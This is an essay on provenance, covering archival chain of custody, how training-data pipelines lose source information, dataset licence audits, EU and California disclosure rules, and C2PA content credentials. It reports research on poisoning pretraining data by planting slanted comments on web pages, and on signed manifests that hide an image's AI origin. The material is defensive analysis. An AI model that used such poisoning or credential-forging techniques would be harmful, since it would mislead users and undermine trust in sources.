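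The archive had never lost track of the files, but until 2005 its security measures had all aimed to stop readers from taking documents out, according to the *Daily Telegraph* report excerpted in History News Network's *British police start inquiry into archives forgery*. Nobody was guarding against readers who brought documents in, and a planted sheet gained the credibility of the file around it. Airminded's *Disturbing*, a historian's blog post, observed that historians routinely doubt their sources but don't usually doubt that they are genuine. Henke sent the *Stern* sheets, which had no institution behind them, for testing within weeks, whereas at Kew eight months passed between the historian's letter and the first laboratory test.

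A sheet-by-sheet inventory made at intake would have let staff find the extra pages by counting. Digital archives need the same precaution. A program that rechecks only the files on its list will miss any added file, because that file has no stored hash to compare. The program also has to compare the contents of each folder with the list.

The archive has since installed cameras and started regular patrols of its reading rooms. In 2007 it moved the forgeries into a separate series, arranged by the file where each was found, and classed them as "non record material". It says that, as far as it can establish, it had never encountered a forgery before 2005, and notes that an official history of the Public Record Office has no index entry for forgery. This is weak evidence, because an undetected forgery would not be in the index.

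### What custody leaves out

Even perfect custody protects only what someone decided to keep. Jenkinson thought archivists should not make that decision, because choosing records for their historical interest would destroy the records' impartiality. He preferred to leave the choice to the offices that created the records. Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, considered this impractical. Tschan cites an estimate that the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as it had from 1776 to 1930. Schellenberg wanted archivists to select the small part with lasting value for research.

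The Canadian archivist Terry Cook objected that Jenkinson's rule could let official whim or state ideology decide what survives. Officials can also withhold records that do survive. *The missing papers at the National Archives*, published by The Conversation, recounts how Britain's Foreign Office held on to colonial-era files until veterans of the Mau Mau uprising, whom the British authorities had tortured in the 1950s, took legal action. Unbroken government custody may have protected the files from outsiders, but it also kept them from people who needed them as evidence against the government.

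Verne Harris concluded from the government archives of apartheid South Africa that archives leave researchers with "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials record only part of what happens, they destroy some of those records on purpose or by accident, and archivists select from the rest. A training collection built from such an archive would have the same gaps, even if the provenance of every document in it were accurate.

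Nesmith (2002) argues in *Seeing Archives* that nobody can avoid or neutralise the influences, archivists among them, that come between people and the past. After the 1848 emancipation in the Danish West Indies, for example, formerly enslaved people testified in English and a court clerk recorded their words in Danish. The records went to Copenhagen in 1919, after Denmark had sold the islands to the United States. Good custody can show that these are the clerk's pages, but it can't recover the witnesses' own words. It also put the pages an ocean away from the witnesses' descendants.

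Archivists responded partly by widening the meaning of provenance. Michetti traces the change through the standards of the International Council on Archives. In 1994 provenance meant the organisation or person that created or kept the records. By 2000 it meant the relationship between the records and that organisation or person, and by 2007 it covered several relationships, including those between records and the functions that produced them. These revisions fit Scott's point about multiple creators better than they fit the criticism of power. Other archivists went further and counted the communities around a record, and archivists themselves, as part of its provenance. Cook wanted archivists and people outside the profession to decide together what is valuable and authentic.

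Nesmith applied the wider idea to a fur trader's birchbark journal from 1802–1803. In his view, its provenance includes the Aboriginal practice of writing on bark, the trader's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who published it in 1999. A reader learns much more from this history than from the names of the trader and his employer, but it is harder to standardise, and Michetti notes that such a broad definition raises problems. Archivists can use PREMIS to record who converted a file and when, but they have to decide which social conditions belong in a journal's description, and they could reasonably disagree.

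## What is recorded about the sources of training data

An archive can document who has held a file and what each holder did to it. A language model benefits only if some of that information stays with the text until training. Developers first send the text through a series of programs, called a pipeline, and each program keeps only part of the source information.

### From the crawl to the training text

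Source information is most complete just after the crawl, when every page still has its code, its address and the time of the crawler's visit. Even then, Common Crawl's copies lack anything that a page's scripts would load, such as most advertising, because the crawler doesn't run scripts. Many websites also block crawlers, and nothing in a collection shows that they are missing.

Extraction strips out menus, links and layout, as it did with the Aldham notice. It can also run together the words of different people. If residents had left comments under the notice, the extraction program might well have kept them. The training text would then contain the engineer's statement followed by a neighbour's opinion of it, with nothing to show where the statement ended.

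Filters then discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language, or rated low quality by a trained classifier. Some filters check each page's address against a blocklist, so the pipeline still has the address at this point. But unless the developers keep a log, someone who finds the May notice in the finished collection can't tell whether a filter removed the April warning or the crawler never reached it.

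Removing duplicates saves computing time, but it loses evidence that an archivist would want. Suppose a local newspaper and a regional health office both reprinted the Aldham notice. If the program keeps only the newspaper's copy out of the three, the surviving address belongs to an organisation that only passed the notice on, and nobody can see that the health office also published it.

Developers next mix text from several collections in chosen proportions, for example by using encyclopedia articles more often than forum posts. The proportions reflect a judgement about whole sources and affect what the model learns. The model receives the mixed text without a record of the proportions.

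Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages into cleaner or more varied text, which may preserve a page's claims but not its wording. Mabillon could compare a charter's set phrases with those of the office that supposedly issued it, whereas a rewritten page has the style of the model that rewrote it. If developers attach the original web address to the new text, they credit that site with sentences that nobody there wrote. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that about two-thirds of the slanted claims an outsider had added to web text kept their meaning after rewriting.

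Much of this loss is avoidable. Developers can keep each page's address and a document number with the text through every step of the pipeline, and log what each filter removes. They could then trace a passage to its source, but the training program would normally still give the model only the text.

### Why a web domain is a poor substitute for an author

A domain, such as example.com, at best identifies the organisation that runs the site. Developers often still have a document's web address, so they can easily treat the domain as if it named the author. The InterPARES requirements separate a record's author from its writer and from the owner of the account that sent it, and a domain does not reliably identify any of these people.

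That organisation may host millions of unrelated writers, as a blogging platform does. A newspaper's site carries agency reports that its own staff did not write, and one author may publish on a dozen sites. Domains also lapse and pass to new owners, so the same address can belong to different publishers in different years, and the address alone doesn't show this break in custody.

Knowing which organisation published a page is not enough to judge the claims on it. Aldham's website might carry both the engineer's notice and the minutes of a public meeting at which a resident said the water was poisoned. Both pages have the same domain, but the notice reports a laboratory result, while the minutes are good evidence only that someone made the claim.

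Comment sections make the problem worse because they give a single page several authors. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to ordinary pages could end up in a training collection. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced existing comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything on live websites, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3, an open training collection.

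Extraction kept 71.9 percent of the added comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 percent of those passed the language filters, and 47.1 percent of those passed the quality filter, which leaves about 5.5 percent. Removing duplicates made no difference. The overall estimate is the product of the three stages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent of crawled pages.

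In their introduction, Graf and colleagues give 0.15 percent. They note that either figure exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, 0.067 percent. The comparison assumes that someone has added text to every page with a comment system, so it measures how exposed a collection is and gives little indication of how much planted text it already contains. The true exposure may be lower, since some sites have protections that a stored copy doesn't show, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

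The filters barely distinguished added text from ordinary comments. They passed 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent of the altered pages, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Quality filters score a whole page, so a bad comment can pass if the article is good. Similarly, the sheets planted at the UK National Archives gained credibility from the files around them.

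It is less certain whether such text changes a model's answers. Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text that included a known dose of statements favouring one company over a competitor. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, a dose of 0.1 percent raised the rate of preference for the favoured company from 52.5 to 71.5 percent. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the rate was 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for a model trained without the statements. Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones. The tests covered three pairs of companies and compared the probabilities that models assigned to prepared sentences, so they don't show what a commercial model would tell a user.

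The proposed remedies require knowing more about a page than its address. Extraction programs could separate comments from the main text, and filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different crawls to see which parts are new. Deleting all comments would be simpler, but it would remove readers' corrections.

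### What dataset makers write down

Documentation usually describes a collection as a whole. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposes that makers document a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Bender and Friedman (2018) propose a similar record of why the makers chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts contain, and who the speakers and annotators were. Neither proposal calls for recording the author of each text.

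Developers document their pretraining datasets very unevenly. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) compares four well-known ones. For WebText, OpenAI published a list of the most common domains and how often each occurred, but no full documentation. The makers of The Pile described its component datasets in some detail. More than a thousand researchers from 60 countries built ROOTS, which covers 59 languages and came with a search tool. The Allen Institute for AI released the code for rebuilding Dolma, an earlier version of the dataset that Graf and colleagues studied. Desai and colleagues found that most pretraining datasets have little or no metadata about context or provenance.

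The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, tried to fill in missing information after the fact. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections that developers use for fine-tuning, some with more than 10 million downloads a month. For each dataset they recorded:

- its names and links on the main hosting sites
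- its languages, tasks, topics, text lengths and format
- its date of publication, which gives the latest date the text could have been written
- its licences and their conditions
- the original source of the text, such as Wikipedia or Reddit
- the institutions whose researchers assembled it
- counts of its citations and downloads

The audit checked licences most closely. Annotators looked for a licence that the dataset's makers had given to the data, rather than to the accompanying code, and compared it with the one shown on hosting sites. On GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, more than 70 percent of the datasets had no stated licence. When Hugging Face did list one, its category of permitted use differed from that of the makers' own licence 66 percent of the time, and was often more permissive. The audit reduced the share of unspecified licences from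 72 to 30 percent.

These rates concern permission to use the data and don't measure how often an author or source is misnamed. Still, a licence is short and has legal consequences, so a dataset's makers have more reason to record it correctly than most other facts about the data. Since licences so often go missing when others copy and repackage the data, less important details probably go missing at least as often.

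The other fields have limits too. "Creators" means the institutions behind the dataset, so a researcher who traces the record to its end finds a university and the word "Reddit". That may be enough for a dispute about permission, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a particular claim is true.

### Provenance that a program can read

A standard format would let software carry source information from one collection to the next. The World Wide Web Consortium published one, PROV, in 2013. It is built on the entities, activities and people in the Consortium's definition of provenance. In a PROV record of the Aldham notice, the web page would be one entity and the extracted text another. An extraction activity would link the two, and the record could list the town as the body responsible for the page. PREMIS, the standard that digital archives use, divides a file's history in nearly the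 same way.

PROV can describe a single document, which a datasheet can't. In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) stored the record inside each image so that the two could not become separated. They used JSON-LD, a text format that links each field to a published definition, to record where an image came from, who collected it and when, how they selected it, and each later change. Plain text has no place for embedded metadata, so a text collection would have to store the record in a separate field, which the next program in the pipeline could drop.

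Vonderhaar and colleagues demonstrated the method on one computer-generated picture, filling in the record by hand. The picture shows two dogs in a park, but the embedded record gives its name as "image_of_person" and its creator as "Author 1". A digital signature would preserve such a mistake. Vonderhaar and colleagues also warn that capturing and reading these records could be difficult for a few hundred thousand images. A pretraining collection can hold billions of documents.

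### What the law makes developers disclose

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and how much detail it gives depends on how the developer obtained the data.

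| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets (more than 3 percent of the public data of that type) | Name and link, or a general description if there is no link |
| Smaller public datasets | General description of their content |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and whether it was text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
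| Pages that the developer crawled or had others crawl | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content |
| Data from users | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, or a description if they are not on the market |

Small companies can list fewer domains, limited to the top 5 percent or 1,000, whichever is lower. Developers report the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and need not reveal how they mixed their sources. The European Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It did not ask for a list of individual works, because the Act requires only a summary.

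If Aldham's website were large enough to be listed, the public would learn that the developer had used something from it. The list wouldn't show which pages, from what year, or whether the April warning was among them. A developer can also avoid the domain list for much of its web text, because the list covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had others crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the developer only has to give its name and a link. Anyone can examine Common Crawl, but they won't know which of its pages the developer kept after filtering.

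The template also leaves out documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from them. The Commission acknowledges that they may strongly influence an answer and invites developers to disclose them voluntarily. Leaving them out makes sense for a law about training, but they are the easiest documents to identify and check.

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether a particular work was in the training data. On 24 August it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the EU market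 before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish the completed form. Where information about an old model is no longer available, they can say so and explain why, so some gaps in the record will be permanent.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) created a similar duty. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code gave developers until 1 January 2026 to post documentation on their websites for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets and state whether the developers used synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on one of their drawings. The documentation may identify a dataset and the period when its makers collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a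 searchable list of works.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, is challenging the law as a violation of its constitutional rights, including free speech. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. As quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judge reasoned that the disclosures help people decide whether to use a model or "rely on information produced by" it. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November.

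The judge's reasoning is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A hospital comparing two models might reasonably prefer one whose developer lists medical journals among its sources. But the summary doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether one answer about a drug is correct. The EU template has the same limit, and its stated aims are mostly to enforce copyright and privacy rights, assess the diversity of the data, and support research and competition.

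### Filtering as appraisal

Desai and colleagues compare the filtering of training text with appraisal, an archivist's decision about which records are worth keeping. The archivist Schellenberg looked for lasting research value, while dataset makers mostly keep text that improves a model's performance on later tasks, and they use a program to judge each page. One popular method scores a page by its resemblance to text that developers already consider good, such as Wikipedia. According to Desai and colleagues, such filters have tended to exclude writing by people from poorer, less educated and rural areas. The makers of C4, a collection of web text, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad words".

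The comparison is useful because it presents a filter's threshold as a decision that someone could have made differently. It also shows that such a filter has little to do with provenance. A length or quality filter could easily remove the Aldham notice, which is two short sentences from a small rural town, but might keep a polished forgery of it.

Filtering differs from archival appraisal in two ways. An archivist appraises a group of records together, knowing which office made them and why, whereas a filter usually scores one page at a time. A filter's decisions can also be easier to review, because someone else can rerun a filter but not an archivist's past judgement. For example, an outsider with Dolma's published code and the original crawl can run the filters again and see what they removed.

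Withdrawing text is harder for dataset makers than for archives. When the UK National Archives confirmed its forgeries, it could move them into a separate, labelled series. The Pile's distributors took it off the web after a copyright complaint, but developers still use it widely. Academics built BookCorpus for a narrower purpose, and Google reused it to train a language model. Its makers no longer distribute it, but it is still available elsewhere.

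Archival scholars who have examined the Data Provenance Initiative's work draw on their own field's history to argue that evidence is always partial, because social conditions and technical decisions both determine what reaches a collection. They think a text's creators should include people besides the copyright holder, such as the annotators who labelled it or the community it describes. They also think documentation can help readers interpret a source but can't settle what it means.

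It is easy to confirm that training data is partial evidence, because blocked crawlers, filters and duplicate removal all leave material out. Website owners chose some of these gaps deliberately, so a developer who tries to fill every gap may override their choices. The audits usually trace data only as far as an institution. Counting more people as creators would correct this, but an engineer would still need a rule for when to stop adding them. The argument about documentation also applies to Aldham, where a complete record could prove that the water department issued the notice, but residents could still disagree about whether to trust the department.

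The labor required is a serious objection to archival care for web text, but describing whole websites instead of single pages would greatly reduce it. Archivists usually treat paper records this way, describing a body of records from one creator and adding detail where it matters. At one minute per page, a billion-page collection would take nearly 17 million hours, or more than 9,000 years for one full-time employee. That employee could spend ten minutes on each of the 100,000 largest websites in about nine years, which a large company could afford. Such descriptions could record who runs a site, whether strangers can post on it and when its ownership changed. They would not identify who wrote a given page, and they would not cover small sites like Aldham's.

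### The University of Virginia's protocol

Archives can also set conditions before sharing material. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) proposes rules that any archive could adopt. The core rule denies access to any model whose training can't be undone, unless a partner can demonstrate item-level provenance and attribution in practice and the archive keeps an enforceable right to stop further use. Lo also requires attribution: "If the AI cannot cite its source, it cannot use the archival material." Lo defines provenance as the ability to trace an AI system's output back to the particular items it used as evidence, which is narrower than the archival sense. Careful labelling of the training text would not be enough to meet this definition, because the system also has to connect each answer to the right item.

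The protocol therefore favours retrieval, which leaves the records under the archive's control. Every statement in an answer must come with a collection number and title, an item number, a pointer to the relevant page or passage if available, the name of the archive and a link. If the system can't supply these, it must reply that the evidence is insufficient or give only the part it can cite. It may not cite a whole collection for a claim that depends on one letter. These rules let a reader check whether a source supports an answer, but not whether the writer of a letter was honest.

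By default, an archive following the protocol refuses to let anyone train or fine-tune a general-purpose model on its holdings because, Lo argues, nobody can realistically remove a document's influence from a trained model. The protocol allows narrow models, trained mainly on one archive's collections, if the archive can have them shut down. A larger model would have to satisfy the core rule, but Lo concedes that a company is unlikely to destroy a large commercial model on request.

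In a companion essay, *Memory Without Origin* (2026), Lo calls a training request a decision about stewardship and warns of deals in which an archive gets its papers digitised in exchange for training rights. Donors gave many of those papers long before anyone could have told them about such a use. A small archive with no scanning budget may still find the offer hard to refuse.

The rules work through contracts, so they bind partners who sign them but not the operator of a crawler that copies an archive's public web pages. They also don't directly govern public-domain material that is free of donor, community and ethical restrictions. If many archives adopt the protocol, their refusals will leave developers with fewer well-documented records to train on, and developers will rely more heavily on the open web.

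## What content credentials prove about a file

Vonderhaar and colleagues stored a provenance record inside a picture of two dogs, but anyone with the file could have changed that record without leaving a trace. Content credentials make such changes detectable. A content credential, technically called a manifest, is a signed record of a file's origin and edits, stored inside the file or linked to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) developed the format and published its first specification in December 2021. C2PA (2026) sets out version 2.3 in full, and version 2.4 was out by July 2026.

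### The parts of a manifest

A manifest consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. Each assertion is a statement about the file, such as the camera model or an edit. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard kinds, and other organisations can add their own. An ordinary manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and an assertion that ties the manifest to the file.

A hard binding is the assertion that ties the manifest to the file, and it contains a hash of the file. If the manifest is inside the file, the software leaves the manifest's bytes out of the hash calculation. Changing one pixel breaks the binding, and so does saving the picture again at lower quality.

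The claim lists every assertion with its hash, and the software signs the claim, so one signature protects all the assertions. If someone edits an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they update the hash to match, the signature is no longer valid.

Under C2PA, the signer vouches only for the assertions that the claim lists as "created". "Gathered" assertions, such as a caption that a user typed, come from elsewhere. A camera may also write its location into ordinary photo metadata, and the hard binding may protect that metadata from changes, but the signer vouches for the location only if a created assertion repeats it.

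A signature shows that someone used a particular secret key. To learn whose key it was, a reader needs a certificate, in which a certificate authority names the key's holder. Web browsers identify websites in the same way. A validator, the software that checks manifests, keeps a list of the authorities it trusts, including those on C2PA's Trust List. C2PA introduced the Trust List in January 2024 for certificates issued to hardware and software, so the certificate normally identifies a product, such as a camera or an editing program, not the photographer.

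A manifest can also list ingredients, the earlier files used to make the current one. An ingredient may be a parent (the previous version of a photograph), a component (a clip in a longer video) or an input (the prompt given to an AI system). The software usually copies the ingredients' manifests into the new file but leaves out their content, so a later reader who doesn't have the original photograph can't recompute its hash. As C2PA explains in its guide to the format, the editing software therefore checks each ingredient when it adds it and records the result, which the reader has to rely on.

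### One photograph, from camera to newspaper

During the 2026 inquiry in Aldham, a newspaper photographer takes a picture of the tap where the town collects its water samples. The camera signs a manifest that gives its model, the time and the location. The photographer crops and brightens the picture in an editing program, which signs a second manifest and lists the camera's picture as its parent. The newspaper's publishing system then adds an update manifest, which is meant for adding information without changing the picture. The system uses it to record the publication and remove the location from the camera's manifest, to protect the photographer's source. A reader then opens the published file in a validator.

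| Check | What the reader knows if it passes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the newest manifest | It follows C2PA's rules | Anyone could have written it |
| Signature | Someone with the publishing system's key signed exactly this claim | A thief may have used the key |
| Time-stamp from an independent authority | The signature existed by that time, while the certificate was in date | The picture may be much older |
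| Revocation status | The certificate's issuer had not withdrawn it | Nobody may have noticed a theft yet |
| Trust list | A recognised authority issued the certificate | The authority may have made a mistake |
| Hashes of the assertions | Nobody has changed the statements since signing | The statements may have been false from the start |
| Ingredients | The editing program recorded that the camera's manifest was valid | The reader can't repeat the check on the original picture |
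| Hash of the file | The picture is the one the editing program saved | The picture may mislead |

C2PA defines three levels of successful validation. A manifest is well-formed if it follows the rules. It is valid if its signature is also correct and was made with a certificate that was in date and not revoked. It is trusted if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the validator's list. "Trusted" describes the signer's certificate, and C2PA leaves readers to decide whether the manifest's statements are true.

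If every check passes, the reader has good evidence that a recognised camera produced the picture and that the newspaper published it in its present form. The reader still can't tell whether the picture shows the right tap. A camera would also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake picture.

The recorded history may also have gaps. If the photographer first cropped the picture in an old program that ignores credentials, then opened it in the newer one, the manifest would not mention the crop. C2PA accepts that provenance is sometimes incomplete and treats the next signer as having implicitly vouched for the missing step. An archivist would call this a gap in the chain of custody and ask what else happened during it.

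The system is already in use for pictures. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, list Adobe Photoshop and camera firmware from Leica, Nikon and Sony among the products that support it, but they also cite a survey in which only 18 percent of AI image generators used labels of this kind. C2PA also runs a conformance programme, in which makers sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products follow the specification. Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* points to a public list of those that qualify.

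### Datasets, models and plain text

A single manifest can cover a whole folder of files by listing hashes for the collection. C2PA gives the folders of an AI training set as an example. Someone who receives a signed folder can check that its files are the ones the developer signed. This would have been useful for the collections discussed earlier, which people copied and repackaged until their licences went missing. A manifest is much less informative than a datasheet unless the developer adds assertions about how they chose the files.

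Manifests can also describe models, mainly as the makers of other files. Version 2.4 has an assertion for disclosing AI use. Google's code file for this assertion, *ai disclosure assertion.proto*, requires the model's type and makes its name and a unique identifier optional. An AI-generated picture can therefore carry the name of the model that made it, and its ingredients can include the prompt.

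A developer could in principle sign a model's weights and list the training folders as ingredients. A reader could then confirm that the weights and folders are the ones the developer signed. But no hash connects the two, because the weights contain no exact copy of the folders. Readers would have to rely entirely on the developer's honesty about whether the model learned from that data.

Embedding a manifest in plain text is harder because a text file has no separate place for extra data. Version 2.3 introduced a method that hides the manifest in the text itself. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes 256 variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any manifest as a string of selectors at the end of a text. The string should survive when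 someone copies and pastes the whole text.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use of variation selectors breaks the standard's rules. They concede that the method is unlikely to disrupt searching or display, the committee's usual complaint about invisible characters. They suspect that the EU's AI Act created some of the urgency, since Article 50 requires AI providers to mark generated text in a machine-readable form.

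The hidden string is also long. The Aldham notice has 80 characters, and a manifest of 5,000 bytes, a plausible size with certificates and a time-stamp, would add 5,000 invisible ones. *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a software package for embedding manifests this way, warns programmers that the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible.

Version 2.4 offers two alternatives, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* also supports both. In source code and similar files, a comment can contain the manifest or a link to it. On a web page, either can go in the page's header, which browsers don't display. Encypher sells related services, and its free code shows that publishers could sign text but not that many do.

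### Carrying a credential through a crawl

Suppose Aldham had signed its notice as a web page. Common Crawl saves a page's code, so a manifest in the header would reach the crawl intact. If the header held only a link, the crawler would also have to fetch the manifest before the town moved or deleted it. In either case, the extraction program would discard the header, and the remaining text would no longer match the hash.

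The invisible characters might last longer, since they are part of the text. But a cleaning program could easily remove them, and trimming a sentence from the notice would mean the hash no longer matched. If the characters reached training, the model would have to process thousands of meaningless characters after two short sentences. It couldn't use them to check the signature, because it predicts tokens and doesn't run the cryptographic calculation.

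To keep the benefit of a credential, developers would have to do the following:

1. Check the credential before extraction, while the page still matches its hash, and store the manifest with the result, the date and the trust list used.
2. Sign the extracted text as a new file with the original page as its parent. The new hash would protect the text, but anyone who wanted to confirm that it came from the page would need the page too.
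3. Keep this record through filtering. When removing duplicates, they should also keep the credentials of the discarded copies, so that a signed copy from the health office would still count as evidence.
4. Put the result into words that a model can use, such as "published by Aldham's water department, signature checked".

If the town's web software signed the page with an ordinary C2PA certificate, the certificate would identify the software. The developer could write "water department" only if the town had used an extension for stating who is behind a file, or if the developer had confirmed the publisher another way.

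A retrieval system has an easier task because it can store the whole page and its manifest next to the search index and link each passage to them. The software can check the signature again when a user asks a question, so a certificate that the authority revoked after the crawl would no longer count. The software should write the "signature checked" label itself and keep it apart from the document's text, because a dishonest publisher could put the same words in the page.

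Most of the tools needed to carry content credentials from a web page to a language model exist, but developers would still have to build a system that does it. C2PA's specifications are optional and don't require crawlers or retrieval systems to pass credentials along.

### A correctly signed manifest that hides AI origin

Nemecek and colleagues tested what happens when a signer leaves something out. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, and added a watermark to each, a 256-bit pattern hidden in the pixels that identified the image as AI-generated. The watermark survives many changes that would remove a manifest.

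They then signed two versions of every watermarked image. The honest manifest recorded that an AI model had created the image. The misleading one recorded only that someone had edited it in a program called PhotoEditor and left out the field for AI origin. They signed both with the same key and certificate.

All 500 misleading manifests passed the cryptographic checks, and all 500 watermarks were still readable. The detector recovered 99.9 percent of the watermark bits on average and never less than 97.3 percent. On images without a watermark, it recovered 50.2 percent, about what guessing would give. Making these files, which Nemecek and colleagues call authenticated fakes, did not require breaking any cryptography.

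Nemecek and colleagues also submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public website for checking manifests. With the accurate manifest, the site identified the image as AI-generated. With the misleading one, it presented the image as edited by a person and did not mention AI. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves. In C2PA's terms, none of the study's manifests was trusted. The researchers expect that a certificate from a recognised authority would remove the warning but not the contradiction, though they did not test this.

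Reading both signals together exposes the contradiction. The researchers' audit checks whether a correctly signed manifest discloses AI origin and whether at least 75 percent of the watermark's bits are readable. They ran it on 3,500 files:

- 500 images with no watermark and no manifest
- 500 with only a watermark
- 500 with a watermark and the honest manifest
- 500 with a watermark and the misleading manifest
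- 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before adding the misleading manifest

The audit classified every file correctly. Even after cropping, at least 90.2 percent of the bits were readable.

The perfect score came from a narrow and favorable test. The researchers had inserted a strong watermark and knew which pattern to look for. They tried only one watermarking method, and the files included no real photographs. A forger who removed the watermark would leave a correctly signed manifest with nothing to contradict it, and the paper cites several demonstrations of watermark removal. Still, the experiment leaves little doubt that a correct signature can accompany a seriously misleading history.

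It is less clear how far C2PA's rules allow the omission. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the specification doesn't require signers to declare AI origin. But C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) states that a manifest for a newly generated AI image must include the AI label, and that every ordinary manifest must contain either a "created" or an "opened" action. The misleading manifest printed in the study has only an "edited" action, so by C2PA's definitions it is not well-formed and therefore not valid. A strict validator should reject it even though its signature is correct.

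A forger could easily satisfy the second rule by adding an "opened" action and listing the AI image as a parent with no credential of its own. The field for declaring that such a parent came from AI is optional. A validator also can't detect when a label required by the first rule is missing, because it compares hashes and signatures and doesn't check whether the pixels look generated.

Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA require signing programs to check for a watermark before issuing a manifest. This would catch someone who opens an AI image in an ordinary editor and exports it as their own work. It wouldn't stop a forger with homemade signing software, but that forger would also need a certificate from a recognised authority.

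The audit needs to check parent manifests as well as the newest one. In C2PA's example of a person editing an AI image, the newest manifest records a human edit, and the AI label is in the parent's manifest. An audit that read only the newest manifest would classify this correctly labeled file as a fake.

A developer who tried to keep AI-generated images out of a training set by accepting any image with a correctly signed manifest and no AI label would have let all 500 through. Requiring a recognised certificate would have excluded them, but also the pictures of every honest photographer whose software lacked one.

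### Missing credentials, bad certificates and privacy

Anyone can delete a manifest from a file, and some websites do it automatically when they process uploads. To address this, C2PA recommends what it calls durable credentials. The publisher keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and software finds it again through a watermark or a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from the visible content that stays much the same after resizing. This recovery works only if the publisher set it up beforehand. Fingerprints are not unique, and Nemecek and colleagues note that an attacker could construct a picture that matches the fingerprint of someone else's picture and so acquires that picture's history.

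A false manifest can pass every check if a thief copies a secret key from a camera, or if an authority issues a certificate to a product that doesn't qualify. Once someone notices, the authority can revoke the certificate, and C2PA can stop trusting an authority from a given date. Genuine pictures signed before the revocation should remain valid, because an independent time-stamp shows that the signature is older. But a time-stamp can also protect forgeries made between the theft and its discovery, unless the authority backdates the revocation.

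C2PA defends the use of certificates by pointing to their long record in web browsers and signed PDF files. It adds that authorities must assess a product's security before issuing a certificate, and that the certificate records the security level. These precautions make a bad certificate less likely, but they don't help a reader recognise one before the authority does.

A camera in the field often has no internet connection, so it can't obtain a time-stamp when it signs a picture. If nobody adds one before the certificate expires, the manifest stops being valid even though nothing is wrong with the picture.

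The main privacy objection is that a complete history can endanger the people in it. Attaching a time and place to a photograph of police violence makes it more convincing, but also makes the person who took it easier to find. C2PA replies that credentials are optional, that the core format doesn't record who the creator is, and that editors can remove sensitive assertions. Any removal stays visible, and nobody may remove the list of actions or the hard binding.

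This is a reasonable compromise for a newspaper that wants to protect a source. It is less reassuring if a camera adds the location by default without the owner knowing. C2PA strongly encourages product makers to let people control what goes into a manifest, but the makers decide whether to do so.

Protecting privacy also makes the evidence weaker. An archivist wants to know who wrote a document, and C2PA's core format deliberately leaves that out.

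If credentials become common, people may begin to suspect every file without one. When asked whether readers should distrust such files, C2PA answers "Maybe" and explains that it doesn't want two tiers of media. Most of the world's documents are older than the format, and many people have good reasons not to sign, so a missing credential is very weak evidence against a file. It is stronger evidence when a picture carries the name of a publisher known to sign everything, and such a picture is worth checking.

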